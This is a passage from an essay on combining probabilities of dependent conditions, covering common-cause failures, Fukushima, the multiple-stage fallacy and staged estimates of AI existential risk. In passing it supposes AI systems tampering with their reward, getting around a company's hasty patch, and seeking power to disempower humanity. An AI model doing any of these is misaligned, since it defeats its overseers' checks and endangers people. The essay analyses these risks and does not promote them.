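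The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies a similar test to power plants. When it assesses a deficiency in a plant's performance, it adjusts the probability that the same problem would have disabled all the backup components of the affected system. In its experience, this shared risk often accounts for a substantial part of a deficiency's importance.

### Where the links come from

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen's engineering course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines two kinds of dependence. Two items have **positive dependence** if the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely, so the probability that both fail is higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. They have **negative dependence** if one failure makes the other less likely.

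A shared cause has two parts. The root cause starts the failure, and the coupling factor is the property that exposes several items to that cause. For example, two pressure sensors may take readings through the same opening in a pipe. If solids plug the opening, both sensors stop working. The blockage is the root cause, and the shared opening is the coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors include shared design, software, staff, procedures and location.

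Most of these have counterparts in Pressman's list. The same *design*, such as search, affects several conditions. Pressman adds that a sufficiently committed search can steer even a kind language model into unkind behavior, so relying heavily on search could also weaken mutual care.

Shared *training data* may matter as much. Pressman attributes the kindness of language models to their training data, since nothing in their architecture requires kindness. Successors that start from a model of human culture might inherit our sociability, curiosity and dislike of monotony together, while successors trained mostly on mathematics and science problems with checkable answers might inherit none of these. Pressman also cites evidence that large models come to represent the world similarly even when their training differs. But Pressman accepts that similar knowledge doesn't guarantee similar goals,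 so this evidence supports a link between the conditions only if successors pick up their goals from the same data.

The same institutions will probably also make many of the decisions. A company in a hurry might settle for a patch against reward tampering that works only until its AI is clever enough to get around it. The same hurry could keep the company from checking whether its systems are conscious or treat each other well.

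The failure of one condition can also directly cause another to fail, which engineers call a cascading failure. For example, successors that have no company can't care about each other. A conditional probability handles this well, as in the earlier correction for company. A shared cause is easier to miss because neither condition affects the other.

Negative dependence is likely when conditions compete for the same resources. If conscious minds need more energy than unconscious ones, a civilization with a fixed supply might have to choose between a few conscious minds and many unconscious ones. Markets could have a similar effect. Pressman mentions an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that competition in a perfectly efficient economy of uploaded minds could eliminate the feeling of free will, and possibly the higher forms of thought that support it. In that case, having many minds would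 make consciousness less likely.

Sometimes even the direction of the dependence is unclear. An agent that gets bored explores more, so it has more chances to discover how to tamper with its reward. But it might also get bored of the tampering and stop.

### How far the answer can move

A reader who doesn't know how the conditions depend on each other can still use their marginal probabilities to set limits on the probability that all of them hold.

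First, all the conditions can't hold together more often than the least likely one holds by itself. Second, the chance that at least one condition fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, because that sum counts every incomplete future at least once. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the lower limit:

p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. These limits are called the **Fréchet bounds**, after Maurice Fréchet, though George Boole worked them out earlier, in the 1850s. Applying them to each condition's probability of failing gives limits on the chance that every condition fails.

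Pressman's six estimates sum to 5.29 if the 0.99 for caring is treated as a marginal probability. The chance that all six conditions hold is therefore at least 5.29 − 5 = 0.29 and at most 0.80. The chance that all six fail is between 0 and 0.01, because caring has a 1% chance of failing.

Both ends are possible. If none of the 100 futures lacks more than one condition, the 20 without consciousness, the 20 with wireheading and the 31 with one of the other failures are all different, so 71 futures lack something and 29 are complete. At the other extreme, the 20 futures without consciousness are the same 20 that have wireheading, and all the other failures occur among them too, so 80 futures are complete and one lacks every condition.

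Knowing that every pair of conditions is independent would narrow the limits. Consciousness fails in 20% of futures, and the chances of the other five failures sum to 0.51. If each of these failures is independent of consciousness, four fifths of its probability falls in futures with consciousness. At most 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.51, or about 0.61, of futures then lack something, so at least 0.39 are complete. At most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 are complete, because consciousness and avoiding wireheading hold together that often. Similarly, all six conditions fail in at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of futures.

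| What the reader knows | All six hold | All six fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only the marginal probabilities | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Every pair is also independent | Within 0.39 to 0.64 | At most 0.001 |
| All six are mutually independent | 0.46 | 0.0000004 |

The assumption of independence matters moderately for Pressman's first product and far more for the second. The true chance that all six hold can be at most 1.7 times the first product, while the true chance that all six fail can be 25,000 times the second. The first product multiplies high probabilities, so each new factor reduces it only a little, and dropping the assumption can't raise it much. The second multiplies low probabilities, and almost all of its smallness comes from treating the failures as independent.

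The 0.01 ceiling on losing everything is doubtful because Pressman's 0.99 for caring is a conditional probability. If caring requires company and is 99% likely when there is company, its marginal probability is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The ceiling then rises to 0.10, because even the most reliable conditions fail in 10% of futures. The range for keeping everything stays at 0.29 to 0.80, because the futures without caring now include all the futures without company.

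### A common cause, worked through

The limits allow any kind of link, including some that are hard to imagine. A model with one shared cause gives a better idea of how a realistic link can change the result.

Take five conditions, each with a marginal probability of 0.85. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a favorable world, in which each condition holds with probability 0.95, and a 20% chance of an unfavorable one, in which each holds with probability 0.45. The difference might be whether developers built the successors on human culture. Within each world, the conditions are independent. The marginal probability is correct:

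0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85.

The chance that all five hold is the average of the chances in the two worlds:

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.45⁵ = 0.62.

The plain product is 0.85⁵ = 0.44. For the chance that all five fail, the model gives

0.8 × 0.05⁵ + 0.2 × 0.55⁵ = 0.010,

while the plain product is 0.15⁵ = 0.00008. The shared cause makes complete success 1.4 times as likely as the product suggests and complete failure about 130 times as likely.

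The test for dependence shows why. The table gives the probability of another success after a run of successes, and of another failure after a run of failures.

| Conditions known so far | Next one holds, if all of those held | Next one fails, if all of those failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

By the chain rule, multiplying down each column gives joint probabilities of 0.62 and 0.010. One failure raises the probability that the world is unfavorable from 0.20 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.97. After that, each further failure has a probability of about one half, but the plain product still uses 0.15.

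### Why both extremes become more likely

The same link makes both total success and total failure more likely because the marginal probabilities are fixed, so if failures occur together more often, successes must as well. For two conditions, the link adds the same amount to both probabilities. In the five-condition model, any two conditions hold together with probability 0.7625 and fail together with probability 0.0625, compared with 0.7225 and 0.0225 under independence. The extra 0.04 makes little difference to the chance that both hold but nearly triples the chance that both fail.

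The general explanation for conditions with equal probabilities is **Jensen's inequality**. Let p be the probability of each condition in a particular world, so that all five hold with probability p⁵. The correct answer averages p⁵ over the possible worlds. The plain product averages p first and then takes the fifth power. The graph of p⁵ curves upward, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality is the resulting rule for averages:

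average of p⁵ ≥ (average of p)⁵

The graph of (1 − p)⁵ also curves upward, so the same argument applies to the chance that all five fail. The two sides are equal only if p is the same in every possible world, in which case there is no shared cause.

Pressman's conditions have different probabilities, so a slightly different argument is necessary. Let the favorable world have probability w. Let condition A have probability a in the favorable world and a′ in the unfavorable one, and let condition B have b and b′. If A and B are independent within each world, then

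P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = w(1 − w)(a − a′)(b − b′).

The right-hand side is positive if the favorable world makes both conditions more likely, and negative if it makes one more likely and the other less likely. Suppose heavy reliance on search makes consciousness less likely, as in the earlier example, but guarantees that successors keep learning. If 87% of other successors keep learning, the marginal probability of learning is still about 0.9. The probability of both consciousness and learning falls to 0.71, below the 0.72 we get by multiplying their separate probabilities.

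With more than two conditions, the product is a lower bound on the probability that all of them hold if the shared cause affects them all in the same direction and nothing else links them. This also holds with more than two possible worlds, as long as the worlds can be ranked from worst to best and each condition is at least as likely in a better world as in a worse one.

Even when every pair of events is positively dependent, the chance that all of them happen can be lower than the product of their probabilities. Adding a second card numbered 222 to Bernstein's four gives each digit a 2/5 chance of being 1 and each pair of digits a 1/5 chance of both being 1, which is more than the 4/25 that independence would give. Every pair is therefore positively dependent, but all three digits still cannot be 1s.

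Whether a shared cause raises the expected value also depends on the value function. The next table compares expected values for the five conditions, with each marginal probability fixed at 0.85.

| Rule | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition necessary | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Additive, equal shares | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| At least four of five | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Any one condition is enough | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

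A person with conjunctive values prefers the failures to occur together, because once one condition has failed, further failures remove no more value, whereas a person who thinks that any one condition is enough prefers them to occur in different futures. This comparison holds the marginal probability of each condition fixed. A new danger that threatened all five conditions would lower those probabilities, so the comparison doesn't imply that such a danger could make the future better.

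### How engineers handle common causes

Reliability engineers call components in a row, like the earlier routers, a series system, and components that back each other up a parallel system. For given component reliabilities, positive dependence makes a series system more reliable than the product suggests, but makes a parallel system less reliable. The second effect is a serious problem because engineers install backup components to make total failure unlikely.

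A **common-cause failure** is the failure of several components because of a shared cause. The most widely used way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let λ be the rate at which a component fails. The model divides it into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers failures that disable all the components at once, so β is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause.

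Rausand and Lundteigen apply the model to two safety devices, either of which is sufficient. Failures stay hidden until the next test, and τ is the time between tests. The average probability that neither device works is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

If λτ is 0.02, each device is out of action 1% of the time on average. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives an estimate that both are out of action 0.01% of the time. With β = 0.05, the formula gives 0.062%, more than six times as much, and four fifths of that comes from the common-cause term.

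Even with β = 0, the formula gives 0.013% rather than 0.01%. Both devices are most likely to be in a failed state just before a test, so the time since the last test is a shared cause. Jensen's inequality explains the difference here too, because the average of the squared time, τ²/3, is larger than the square of the average time, τ²/4.

Adding backups can reduce the first term but not the second, the common-cause term. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the common-cause term is the same for a system that needs one of two devices and for one that needs two of three, because the model assumes that a common cause always disables every device.

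The same floor applies to Pressman's second product. Suppose a single event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing all six conditions, and Pressman's marginal probabilities stay the same. The chance of losing everything is at least 0.001, which is at least 2,500 times Pressman's figure, while the chance of keeping everything barely changes, from 0.462 to 0.464. To defend the figure of 4 in 10 million, Pressman would have to be almost certain that no such event will happen.

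A common cause often does not disable everything. In the binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen date to 1977, shocks arrive at random and each component has some chance of surviving them. This is closer to the model with two worlds, where each condition still has a 45% chance in the unfavorable world. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, cover this model among others that allow simultaneous failures. They also stress that two systems with the same number of failed components can have very different remaining lifetimes, depending on which components failed. For futures, too, it matters which conditions a common cause removes. Under the earlier sorting of the conditions, losing company and mutual care together removes much less value than losing consciousness and learning together.

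### Choosing the strength of the link

Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. Humphreys proposed one in 1987 that scores eight features of a system, such as how similar and how well separated its components are, and gives values from 0.1% to 30%. The checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of these questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

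These difficulties come partly from a lack of data. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together. Forecasters of the far future have no failure records of either kind, so they can't use engineers' values for β, though they can still ask, as engineers do, what the components have in common.

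Analysts can also assume too much dependence. NRC staff have discussed the need for better guidance on how to group components that might fail from a shared cause, because uncertainty in the modeling can lead to an overestimate of the risk. Two components from the same manufacturer may have little else in common. Similarly, all six of Pressman's conditions concern AI, but that doesn't show that they are dependent. A proposed link needs a mechanism, such as the effect of search on both consciousness and wireheading.

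### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how wrong a product of probabilities can be when the components share a weakness. The plant needed electricity to cool its reactors after they shut down. This normally came from outside power lines, with diesel generators and then batteries as backup.

The earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami then flooded the site. Tokai University (2025) lists 12 emergency diesel generators, of which only one, at Unit 6, kept working. Pal Vincze, an engineer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in the agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* that the others "were drowned." The water also reached some of the batteries. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

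Suppose an analyst had given each generator a 5% chance of failing when needed, and assumed independence. The probability that exactly 11 of the 12 would fail is

12 × 0.05¹¹ × 0.95,

or about 6 in 100 trillion. The 5% is invented, but no reasonable figure would rescue the calculation. The useful number was the probability of a wave high enough to reach the generators, and it was not among the factors.

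The IAEA's recommendations, reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, called for safety measures that are independent of each other and different in kind, so that one hazard cannot disable them all. Adding more of the same generators in the same place would have lowered the product of their failure probabilities without making the plant much safer.

### When the plain product is good enough

If the conditions are mutually independent, multiplying their marginal probabilities gives the exact probability of any combination of successes and failures. If they are dependent, the product can still be exact for one combination by coincidence, as in the example where three linked conditions all held in 36 of 100 futures. But nobody could tell that it was exact without already knowing the joint probability.

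If a shared cause pushes every condition in the same direction and nothing else links them, multiplying their separate probabilities gives a *lower bound* on both the chance that all hold and the chance that all fail. If this describes Pressman's list, the chance of keeping everything is at least 0.46, and the chance that every condition fails is at least 4 in 10 million. The second figure isn't reassuring, because the true chance could be much higher. If each success instead makes the next less likely, as when conditions compete for energy, the product is an *upper bound* on the chance that all hold.

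When the conditions' chances of failure sum to a small number, the product is a fair approximation to the chance that all of them hold, however the conditions depend on each other. For six conditions at 0.98 each, the chances of failure sum to 0.12. The product is 0.89 and the Fréchet bounds are 0.88 and 0.98, so the product is off by at most about 0.09. Pressman's chances of failure sum to 0.71, which is too large for this guarantee. Pressman's product of 0.46 is a fair approximation only if the links between conditions are fairly weak, like the one between consciousness and wireheading that raised it to 0.48.

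Multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely failures gives a nearly useless estimate of the chance that they all happen, unless there is strong evidence that they have separate causes. It is better to find the most likely single cause of them all and estimate its probability directly. For Pressman's list, this could mean estimating how likely someone is to combine a very powerful search with a crude, handwritten goal, and how many of the six conditions the resulting AI would still meet.

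## How the length of the list and small errors change the answer

Even with the right allowance for dependence, errors in the individual estimates affect the product, and a long list magnifies them. Ten independent conditions at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.85 each, they give about 0.20. Hardly anyone can tell 0.95 from 0.85 when the subject is the far future, yet that difference changes the chance that all ten conditions hold from three in five to one in five.

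How much this matters depends on the value function. Under the additive rule with equal shares, the two expected values are 0.95 and 0.85, so the error in the result is no larger than the error in the estimates. Under the conjunctive rule, it is four times as large. The estimated chance of total failure changes most in relative terms, because tripling each chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.15 multiplies the chance that all ten fail by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

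### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

The error in a product depends on the proportion by which each estimate is wrong. Suppose that each of n estimates is typically off by a small proportion s. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the product is typically off by about s√n. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, the product is off by about sn. For ten estimates that are each off by 2%, the product is off by about 6% in the first case and about 20% in the second.

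Pressman's list shows the same contrast. Five of the six estimates are multiples of 10%, so a 0.9 could stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95. The product would be 0.34 if the exact values were all at the bottom of their ranges and 0.61 if they were all at the top. But if the rounding errors are unrelated, they typically move the product of 0.46 by only 0.03 or 0.04. Rough estimates are therefore fairly harmless unless they tend to be too high or tend to be too low. The long-running argument about multiplying lists of probabilities is mostly about whether the estimates have such a bias.

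### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver's article listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces his explanation that the 2% comes from giving Trump a 50% chance at each stage. The exact figure is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

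Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so Trump's win alone doesn't show that the 2% estimate was wrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* offers stronger evidence by comparing Silver's rule with prediction markets. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's rule then implied a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of winning the nomination, while prediction market prices implied 75%. The article allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable the previous August. The likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each remaining one.

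Yudkowsky named the **multiple-stage fallacy**, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He objects that a determined person can do this for almost any outcome, including ones that happen. Several different mistakes can produce the fallacy.

By the chain rule, the probability of each stage must be conditional on success at all the earlier ones. Silver certainly knew this, but the rule is hard to follow because, as Arbital suggests, people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

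An invented example shows how much updating can matter. Suppose Trump has an 80% chance of being a weak candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.4, and a 20% chance of being a strong one, who passes each with probability 0.9. Before the race starts, his probability of passing any given stage is 0.5, as in Silver's rule, but each success makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate.

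| Stage | Silver's rule | Example, given success at all earlier stages | Product so far in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heightened scrutiny | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Winnowing | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Delegate accumulation | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Endgame | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The example gives Trump an 11% chance at the start, seven times Silver's figure, and a 72% chance after four stages, close to the market price. Silver came to think that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate, according to a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter.

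The comparison with the market is a little unfair to Silver. By March, traders knew how Trump had passed the four stages, including his margins and which rivals had dropped out. In August, "passes four stages" also covered futures in which he barely passed them, so the right number for Silver may have been below 75%. It is still hard to see how it could have been as low as 25%.

**Middling probabilities.** Many people are uncomfortable giving a probability close to 1. Someone who never goes above 0.9 can't give a list of ten conditions more than 0.35, or a list of twenty more than 0.12, however good the evidence. To be 90% confident that ten conditions all hold, you need an average of about 0.99 for each. Arbital points out that the market's 75% for Trump's nomination amounted to roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention.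 Without a market behind them, those numbers might have sounded overconfident. People who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid such numbers, even when the numbers are right.

Pressman's 0.99 for caring is an exception to this habit. Rounding it down to 0.9 would have reduced the product from 0.46 to 0.42.

**Overlooked routes.** The product gives the probability that the outcome happens *by way of every listed stage*. The full probability is

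P(outcome) = P(outcome, with every stage) + P(outcome, without at least one stage).

Silver's sixth stage was a possible fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates in the fifth stage. A list for a good future would make the equivalent mistake if it required two conditions when either one would be enough, as might be the case with boredom and active learning.

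Splitting a condition into parts shouldn't change the answer. If consciousness has a probability of 0.8 and someone divides it into two steps, the steps' probabilities must still multiply to 0.8, so each might be about 0.89. Someone who gives each step 0.8 will get 0.64 instead. Anyone who wants a low number can therefore get one by adding steps, and may do so without noticing.

### The case for multiplying anyway

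Yudkowsky concluded that people should never reason this way, since even Silver couldn't do it well. The example he considered worst was a page by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepted that people can mislead themselves by misusing the method, but he denied having done so and thought it was probably a good approach in general.

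Kaufman is right about the arithmetic. By the chain rule, multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct probability that all the stages happen. If the product is wrong, at least one input is wrong, and readers can check each one on the list. Silver's critics could identify his mistake because he had written down the stages and the 50%, not just the final 2%.

The Silver case is also weaker evidence against multiplication than it seems. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) records his later estimates as 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. No state had voted by early January, so at least four stages remained and the original rule would have given no more than about 6%. Silver had stopped applying the rule mechanically, but most of his estimates were still below the 10% he later considered reasonable.

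Silver explained that his early forecasts were educated guesses, not based on a statistical model, and that history offered too few comparable candidates to justify such a low figure, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. Both faults would have existed without the stages, but the list may have made it harder for him to change course. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by a rival forecaster, argued that people could have recognized Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that FiveThirtyEight had committed itself to the wrong path by using its six stages.

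### The same mistake with lists of dangers

A list of ways to fail leads to the opposite error. Twenty independent dangers at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one occurs, and twenty at 1% each give 18%. Someone who feels silly writing down anything below 5% will find that disaster is likely whenever the list is long enough. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a person who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. The person has no particular information about a year like 2093, so a 99% chance of survival seems reasonable. Using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

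Avoiding twenty dangers means meeting twenty conditions, so the arithmetic is the same as before. A long list of requirements makes the outcome that depends on them look unlikely, whether that outcome is a good future or a catastrophe. Pressman's estimates are used to calculate both the probability of keeping everything and the probability of losing everything. If the estimates are too close to 50%, the first result, 0.46, is too low, and the second is raised because the failure probabilities being multiplied are too high. But the missing updates lower the second result, and their effect is much larger.

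### Staged estimates of AI risk

The best-known dispute about a staged estimate concerns Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, first made the work public in April 2021. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how having power would help those plans. Carlsmith gave six premises about them, each with a probability that assumes all the earlier ones. In 2023 the company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

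| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power harmfully, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
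| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

These are historical numbers, not current forecasts. Carlsmith had already moved to more than 10% by May 2022.

Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed in his published comments on Carlsmith's report that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number was much too low. Carlsmith had anticipated the worry about splitting the argument into stages. He warned that it may be hard to imagine updating on earlier premises, that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for the last reason.

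But he also pointed out that compressing an argument into one or two steps can hide how many things must be true for it to hold, and that a bias in one method doesn't make the alternatives better. When he tried low and high inputs, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what considerations he had in mind.

The superforecasters' overall probability was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. This gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it can also arise without anyone making a mistake, because a group's medians can multiply to far less than its typical member believes. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 0.9 and 0.1, another gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the third gives 0.1 and 0.1. The median for each premise is 0.1, so the medians multiply to 0.01. The three people's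 own products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, with a median of 0.09.

In the table, the superforecasters gave the first three premises together a higher probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with 21%. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the last three premises. The final premise is largely about value, and Carlsmith considered it substantially a philosophical question and was less inclined to defer to the forecasters on it. Without that premise, the product is about 5% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so more than half of the superforecasters' reduction at that step comes from doubting that disempowerment would be so bad.

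A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gives a more recent staged estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The review lists five ways humanity might avoid losing everything to misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours. Harms reproduces the list in a critical reply. The last column below shows the results of multiplying the numbers.

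| What prevents the catastrophe | Chance, if nothing above has | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe enough | 70% | 63.0% |
| Better safety methods work | 70% | 18.9% |
| People notice the danger and shut it down | 60% | 4.9% |
| AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% |
| Nothing | | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because each estimate explicitly assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Trump was very likely to pass the later stages if he passed the first few, but misaligned AI wouldn't come close to guaranteeing that everyone dies.

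Harms answers that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it right. If ordinary training has failed, safety is probably harder to achieve than the blogger expected, which is a reason to trust other methods less. Lowering the second of the two 70% figures, the one for those other methods, to 50% raises the final risk from 2.6% to 4.3%. Harms also lists routes to disaster that the stages omit, such as people misusing AI that obeys them, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence. The blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8%, about three times the figure for misalignment. So the 2.6% is low partly because it covers only one kind of AI catastrophe.

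### What people do when they judge the whole

Experiments suggest that when people skip the list and judge the whole outcome directly, their estimates are often too high. Direct judgement is therefore not necessarily safer, even if multiplying tends to give numbers that are too low.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between two gambles, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in a 1974 article. One paid out if the person drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people bet on the seven draws, although the probability of winning was 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 for the single draw.

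People made the opposite mistake when they needed only one success. The chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red is 0.52, but most people preferred a single draw with a 0.50 chance of success. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a compound event's probability stay too close to the probability of its components. They start from the 90% or the 10% and don't adjust enough. The true probabilities are so close together that these choices show the direction of the error better than its size.

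In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported a stronger effect. They described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, with a degree in philosophy and a concern for social justice. When they asked 142 students which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the **conjunction fallacy**.

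Experts made this mistake too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to believe even though it required two events instead of one.

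These results are compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy because the two errors affect different judgements. People in the experiments judged the whole outcome, while people making a staged estimate judge only the parts and then multiply. Someone can therefore underrate every part and still overrate the whole. Suppose the right number for each of ten conditions is 0.95, which makes the right answer for the whole list 0.60. A person who thinks each condition is 0.85 likely will get 0.20 by multiplying, but if asked about the whole list at once, the same person may start from 0.85 and come down only to 0.75.

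The marbles also differ from the stages of a political campaign. Bar-Hillel's participants knew what was in the bag, and one draw had no effect on the next, so earlier draws gave them no reason to revise the odds. Nobody knew Trump's underlying chances, and each success was evidence about them.

The way the question is presented may also affect the estimate. "Conscious, curious beings who care about each other" describes a civilization that is easy to imagine, and its details fit together as Linda's do. Answering six separate questions about whether AI will fail in some way draws attention to the obstacles. A reader who finds the description likely but gets a low probability from multiplying the answers may be responding to the same facts presented in two ways.

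### Conditions missing from the list

Multiplying by another probability can't raise a product, so the result is too high if the list leaves out something that a good future needs. Pressman lowered 0.46 to one third for this reason. Adding three more conditions at 0.9 each would have lowered it by about the same amount.

Any such allowance should be estimated as if all the listed conditions hold, because a civilization that is already conscious, sociable and curious may be more likely than others to have whatever else matters. Someone who thinks of five missing conditions and gives each a cautious 0.9 would cut the product to 0.27, and could easily be making Silver's mistake.

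Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* lists specific obstacles, such as a law against running people in simulation, and includes an "other" row for problems that nobody has thought of. Kaufman invites readers to move probability out of "other" when they can name a new problem. This makes the allowance for unknown problems visible and prevents a newly named obstacle from counting twice, once by name and once as part of the unknown.

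Adding missing items to a list can raise or lower the answer. Pressman's list may leave out requirements for a good future, and adding them would lower its product. Carlsmith's may leave out routes to a catastrophe, so his estimate had to go up. A single list can have both kinds of gap.

These effects apply to the probability that every condition holds. If value is instead additive, with an equal share for each condition, adding three conditions, each with probability 0.9, would raise the expected value of Pressman's list from 0.88 to 0.89.

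### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who writes 0.8 for consciousness may be fairly sure that the probability is about 0.8, or may have no idea whether it is closer to 0.6 or to 1. A single number doesn't distinguish these cases. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much this can matter.

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars, we see no sign of other civilizations. People often try to answer this by multiplying factors such as the fraction of planets with life and the fraction of those on which intelligence develops. Sandberg and colleagues give a simplified example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average of each factor is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilization at any given star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of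 civilizations is 100. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the lack of any sign of other civilizations seems to need a special explanation.

They then drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the factors, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases. The average number of civilizations was still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounted for much of that average. If a few factors happen to be small, the product can easily fall below one in 100 billion, and a galaxy without civilizations becomes likely.

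The same thing happens with published guesses. Sandberg and colleagues took estimates of each factor from the literature and combined them at random. The mean was 53 million detectable civilizations and the median was 100, yet 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one.

Ranges make less difference for a list of conditions about a single future than they did in the galaxy example. If the uncertainties about the probabilities are unrelated, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the estimate stays at 0.46. Ranges mattered more for the galaxy because 100 billion stars all depended on the same unknown product, and a single future has no such repetition.

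Using ranges does change the answer when the estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that ten conditions are all 0.95 likely or all 0.85 likely. The two products are about 0.60 and 0.20, which average 0.40, while using 0.90 for every condition gives only 0.35. A common cause has the same effect, but here the conditions share the forecaster's uncertainty about them.

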